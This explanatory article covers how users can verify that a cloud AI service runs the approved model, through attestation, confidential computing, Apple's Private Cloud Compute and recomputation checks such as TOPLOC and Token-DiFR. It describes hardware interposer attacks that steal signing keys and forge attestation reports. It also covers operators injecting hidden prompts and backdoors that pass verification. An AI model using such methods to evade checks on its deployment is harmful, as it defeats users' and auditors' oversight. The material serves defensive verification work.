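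1. The hospital's software sends the server a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
2. The processor signs a report that contains the nonce, the measurements (hashes) of the software the server loaded, and a new public key for the hospital to use.
3. The hospital's software checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and looks for its own nonce in the report.
4. It compares the measurements with the published values for the software it expects.
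5. If everything matches, it encrypts the records with the server's new public key and sends them.

The nonce stops the operator from reusing an old report. Otherwise, the operator could save a report on Monday, change the software on Tuesday and send Monday's report to the hospital. If the operator gets a report from a server running unmodified software but sends the records to another server, the second server can't read them because it doesn't have the private key that matches the new public key.

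### What the report has to cover

Even a genuine report may not identify the model. The hardware records measurements much as measured boot does, and on an ordinary server measured boot ends before the Python libraries and weights load. The table shows what an operator could change if the report left something out.

| Missing from the report | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Weights | Run a smaller, compressed or retrained model |
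| Serving code and libraries | Edit answers, or replace the weights after loading them |
| Settings | Add hidden instructions to every prompt, or change how the software picks tokens |
| GPU firmware | Run firmware that lets other programs read or change the weights |

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) note in *TOPLOC* that companies may cut costs by using less precise numbers, or add hidden instructions that favour their own interests.

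To include the weights, the measured software can hash the weight file and add the hash to the report. The start-up software can also contain the root hash of a disk image that holds the weights, as with dm-verity. This works for secret models too, because the developer only has to publish the hash. Since a hash only identifies a file, a user can't tell whether a safety evaluator tested the same model unless the evaluator publishes the hash of the version it tested.

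Like a signature check, the report covers only what the server loaded, not bits that flip in GPU memory later.

### Protecting a CPU and a GPU together

Attestation would be of little use if the operator could change the software after the processor signed the report. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a confidential virtual machine, which is an operating system and its programs, isolated from everything else on the server. Intel's older SGX protects a smaller area called an enclave. In each case, the CPU encrypts the protected memory and blocks the operator's software from accessing it, even with root access.

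A language model also needs a GPU, and Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode too. The virtual machine requests a signed report from the GPU and checks the GPU's firmware. They then set up encryption keys so that the weights and prompts are unreadable as they travel between the CPU and the GPU. The user needs evidence about both chips, and evidence that this GPU is connected to this virtual machine.

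As with files, encrypting memory doesn't reveal whether someone has changed it. Suppose a server starts up with its safety filter off, and a block of memory stores 0 while the filter is off and 1 once it is on. An attacker with a device on the memory wires can't read the block, but can copy its encrypted form during start-up and put it back later. The CPU then decrypts it to 0 and turns the filter off.

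A check value, calculated from the block and a secret key, would reveal most changes to the block. It wouldn't stop this replay attack, because the attacker could copy and restore the check value along with the block. To detect a replay, the CPU also has to record, somewhere the attacker can't reach, which version of each block is the latest.

Current servers mostly lack these extra protections. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that SGX on personal computers had stronger memory encryption, but only for up to 512 megabytes. Server versions dropped protection against changes and replays to cover up to a terabyte, which large models need. Intel says its standard memory encryption does not protect against either when the attacker has physical access. Some newer Xeon processors have an optional mode that adds check values.

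### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The original servers use Apple's own chips. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* says each of these servers runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for it, and can't compile new code while running. The model's files have the same kind of integrity protection as the code. Administrators can't log in remotely.

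When a phone needs a server to process a request, it gets a list of available servers and checks their certificates and attested measurements. It encrypts the request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. The log is append-only, so Apple can't remove a release without people noticing. To spy on one user with special software, Apple would have to list that software publicly, or the user's phone would not send the request.

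The log entry contains only measurements at first. Apple promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, or sooner if an update becomes available, so a malicious release could run for weeks before outsiders could examine it. But the log entry would remain, and researchers could later prove that the release had run.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download each release and run it on a Mac, where they can query demonstration models. Apple's list of what it publishes includes the operating system, applications and other executable code, but not the weights of the models that answer users. Outsiders can therefore check much more about the software than about the model.

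Apple also planned for attackers with physical access. It takes detailed images of each server's components during manufacturing, fits a tamper switch and inspects the server again at the data centre. A relay run by an outside company hides the user's internet address, and each request goes to only a few servers. These last two measures make it hard for an attacker who has taken over one server to direct a particular person's requests there.

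### Three attacks with cheap hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Memory type | Cost of equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Under €50 | Ability to read and change memory protected by SGX |
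| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that signs SGX attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys for forging SGX and TDX reports, and a signing key from inside an AMD virtual machine |

Battering RAM alters the electrical signals so that a memory address points to a different location. KU Leuven, the Belgian university that did much of the work, says the attack works on both Intel and AMD servers and leaves no trace. Maintenance staff at a data centre could have enough access to carry it out.

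WireTap and TEE.fail only record the encrypted data as they pass. The recordings are still useful to an attacker because the encryption is deterministic, which means the same data at the same address always look the same when encrypted. To sign a report, the processor works through a secret number a few bits at a time and looks up a prepared value for each group of bits. The attacker can recognise the encrypted form of each value, work out the secret number from the order of the look-ups, and then calculate the signing key.

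SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap found the key within 45 minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes and also requires control of the server's kernel. A dishonest operator already has that control.

A stolen signing key is more dangerous than data stolen from one machine, because the attacker can use it to forge reports for other machines. Attackers could get a key by taking apart their own server, without going near the data centre they claim to be using. Chuang and colleagues got their key from a machine that Intel's system still rated as up to date and fully trusted.

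To show what this could mean for AI, they forged a report for a TDX virtual machine and combined it with a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer. This let an application for chatting with a language model pass Nvidia's attestation check while running without any protection. The GPU's own security was intact, but the user had no reliable evidence that the GPU was part of the server. An operator in this position could read every prompt or run a different model.

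### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work, but Intel says they fall outside what its memory encryption was designed to stop. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel's optional check values can help against Battering RAM, but they wouldn't stop an attacker from recording the encrypted data.

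The companies' position is reasonable for customers who trust the data centre's guards and technicians and worry mainly about hackers. It is much less reassuring for customers who chose confidential computing because they didn't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues found several blockchain services in this second group, including some that let anyone with an approved processor join from anywhere.

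Chuang and colleagues wrote in a 2026 conference poster that Intel can't change the encryption in current processors with a software update, so they expect such attacks to remain possible. Some services have responded by checking that a server is in a known data centre, or by accepting only processors on a list. These checks make it harder to use a key stolen from a server in someone's home. But users then have to trust whoever vouches for the data centre, which brings back some of the trust that attestation was meant to replace.

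Apple now has to deal with the same problem. On 8 June 2026, it announced that Private Cloud Compute would also run on Google's servers, which use Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential mode. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two measures that should make a TEE.fail-style forgery harder:

- Apple keeps an append-only list of all the Google hardware in the system, so a processor from elsewhere shouldn't be accepted.
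- For parts that could leak user data, the evidence has to come from at least two independent vendors, so a stolen Intel key shouldn't be enough on its own.

One likely source of the second signature is Google's Titan chip. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the chip as the basis for checking the servers' hardware and start-up software. An insider with access to a listed server might still be able to read its memory. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that the full protections weren't in place at the announcement. Apple planned to phase them in over the summer.

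### When a repaired GPU looks like an altered one

Attestation can also fail on a server that nobody has attacked. Nvidia permanently switched off faulty memory channels in some of its Hopper GPUs so that customers could keep using the cards. This repair changed the measurements that the GPUs report. According to an Nvidia advisory, older drivers didn't recognise the new values, so working GPUs could fail attestation. Driver version r550.127.05 fixed this.

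The failure message showed only that the measurements didn't match, which an operator would also expect after tampering. Staff might have assumed an attack and removed a working GPU or, if they knew about the problem, dismissed a real attack as another repaired card. To tell a repaired card from an attack, they would need Nvidia's records of which cards it had repaired, or a driver that accepts the legitimate values.

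### Recomputing answers on trusted hardware

A user can avoid relying on the server's hardware by having a verifier run the same model on a trusted machine and compare the results. The verifier can process the prompt and the finished answer together in a single pass, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times as efficient as generating the answer again one token at a time.

Comparing outputs exactly rarely works, because rounding differs between GPUs and batch sizes. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most likely token. A verifier needs a way to tell harmless rounding differences from those caused by a different model.

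TOPLOC checks the largest numbers in the model's last layer, since rounding affects small numbers more. In a test by Ong and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, exponents from the original run and the check matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest numbers, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

For every 32 tokens, the company running the model sends a record of the 128 largest numbers and their positions. TOPLOC stores this record in 258 bytes as the coefficients of a polynomial whose curve passes through all 128 points. The verifier recalculates the numbers and accepts small differences. For BF16, it allows up to 38 of the 128 exponents to differ and limits the average and median differences between the fractions.

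Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, with no false alarms across several types of GPU. But Karvonen and colleagues say its fixed limits are too loose to detect smaller changes such as quantisation.

TOPLOC also can't show that the model wrote the answer. A dishonest company could write any text it liked, run the correct model over it and send the resulting record, which would pass the check.

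### Sharing the random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, also checks how tokens are chosen. The random part of that choice comes from a starting number called a seed. If the company and the verifier use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token.

Many serving programs add random noise to each token's score and pick the token with the highest total. The table gives a simplified example for the question "What is the capital of France?"

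| Token | Model's score | Noise from the shared seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Lyon | 3.9 | 1.2 | 5.1 |
| Rome | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The verifier's copy picks "Paris". If the company's server returned "Lyon", the gap is only 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it returned "Rome", the gap is 3.9, which is much more suspicious. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with those from machines known to run the correct model.

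In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. With 300 tokens of output, the method could almost perfectly distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits from the original. It also detected both wrong seeds and simulated bugs of the kind that can go unnoticed for weeks. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed records of the model's intermediate results. It needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation, but like TOPLOC it doesn't check how the software picked the tokens.

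Small changes are harder to catch when honest machines produce different results. For a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3, the verifier had to accept results from both A100 and H200 GPUs. This made it difficult to detect a slight increase in temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is. The verifier therefore needs a list of accepted hardware and an exact specification, including the weights, number format, sampling settings and seed.

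### What checking costs

The only extra data Token-DiFR needs from the company is the seed. For open models, users can do without the seed by asking the service to always pick the most likely token. The main burden is running the verifier's copy of the model, which takes less computing if the verifier checks only a random sample of answers.

Suppose a verifier checks 5% of answers at random. If a company used the wrong model for 100 answers, the verifier would have a 99.4% chance of checking at least one of them. If the company altered only one answer, for one important customer, the verifier would have a 5% chance of checking it. Sampling is therefore good at detecting cheaper substitute models and persistent faults but poor at detecting targeted attacks.

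*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model on computers belonging to many different people. Verifiers checked random batches and penalised contributors whose results failed. The project reports that checking was up to 100 times as fast as generating the answers, far above the typical speedup that Karvonen and colleagues give.

Cryptographic proofs could, in principle, show that a server did a calculation correctly without anyone repeating it, but they are still far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds to prove each token from Llama-2-7B, so proving a 500-token answer would take about 15 days.

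| | Attestation | TOPLOC | Token-DiFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user gets the result | Before sending data | After the answer | After the answer |
| What the user has to trust | The chip makers, and physical security | The verifier's machine and copy of the weights | The same |
| Detects a substituted model | Yes, if the report covers the weights | Yes, if the change is large enough | Yes, given enough tokens |
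| Detects arithmetic errors from a faulty chip | No | Sometimes, in checked answers | Sometimes, in checked answers |
| Hides prompts from the operator | Yes, with confidential computing | No | No |

Recomputation is easiest for open models, because anyone can download the weights. For a secret model, the developer or an auditor with access to the weights has to do it, and ordinary users have to trust their results.

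### Why an approved model may still have a backdoor

Both approaches only compare the running model with an approved one. As with a signature, a matching hash in an attestation report doesn't rule out a backdoor planted during training. Recomputation doesn't either, because the verifier's copy would give the same malicious answer to a prompt containing the trigger, and the check would pass.

A backdoor that appears only after compilation is a partial exception. A verifier that ran the uncompiled model could get a different result from the server's if its sample included the trigger. But if the verifier used the same compiler and type of GPU to reduce rounding differences, it would reproduce the backdoor and find nothing wrong.
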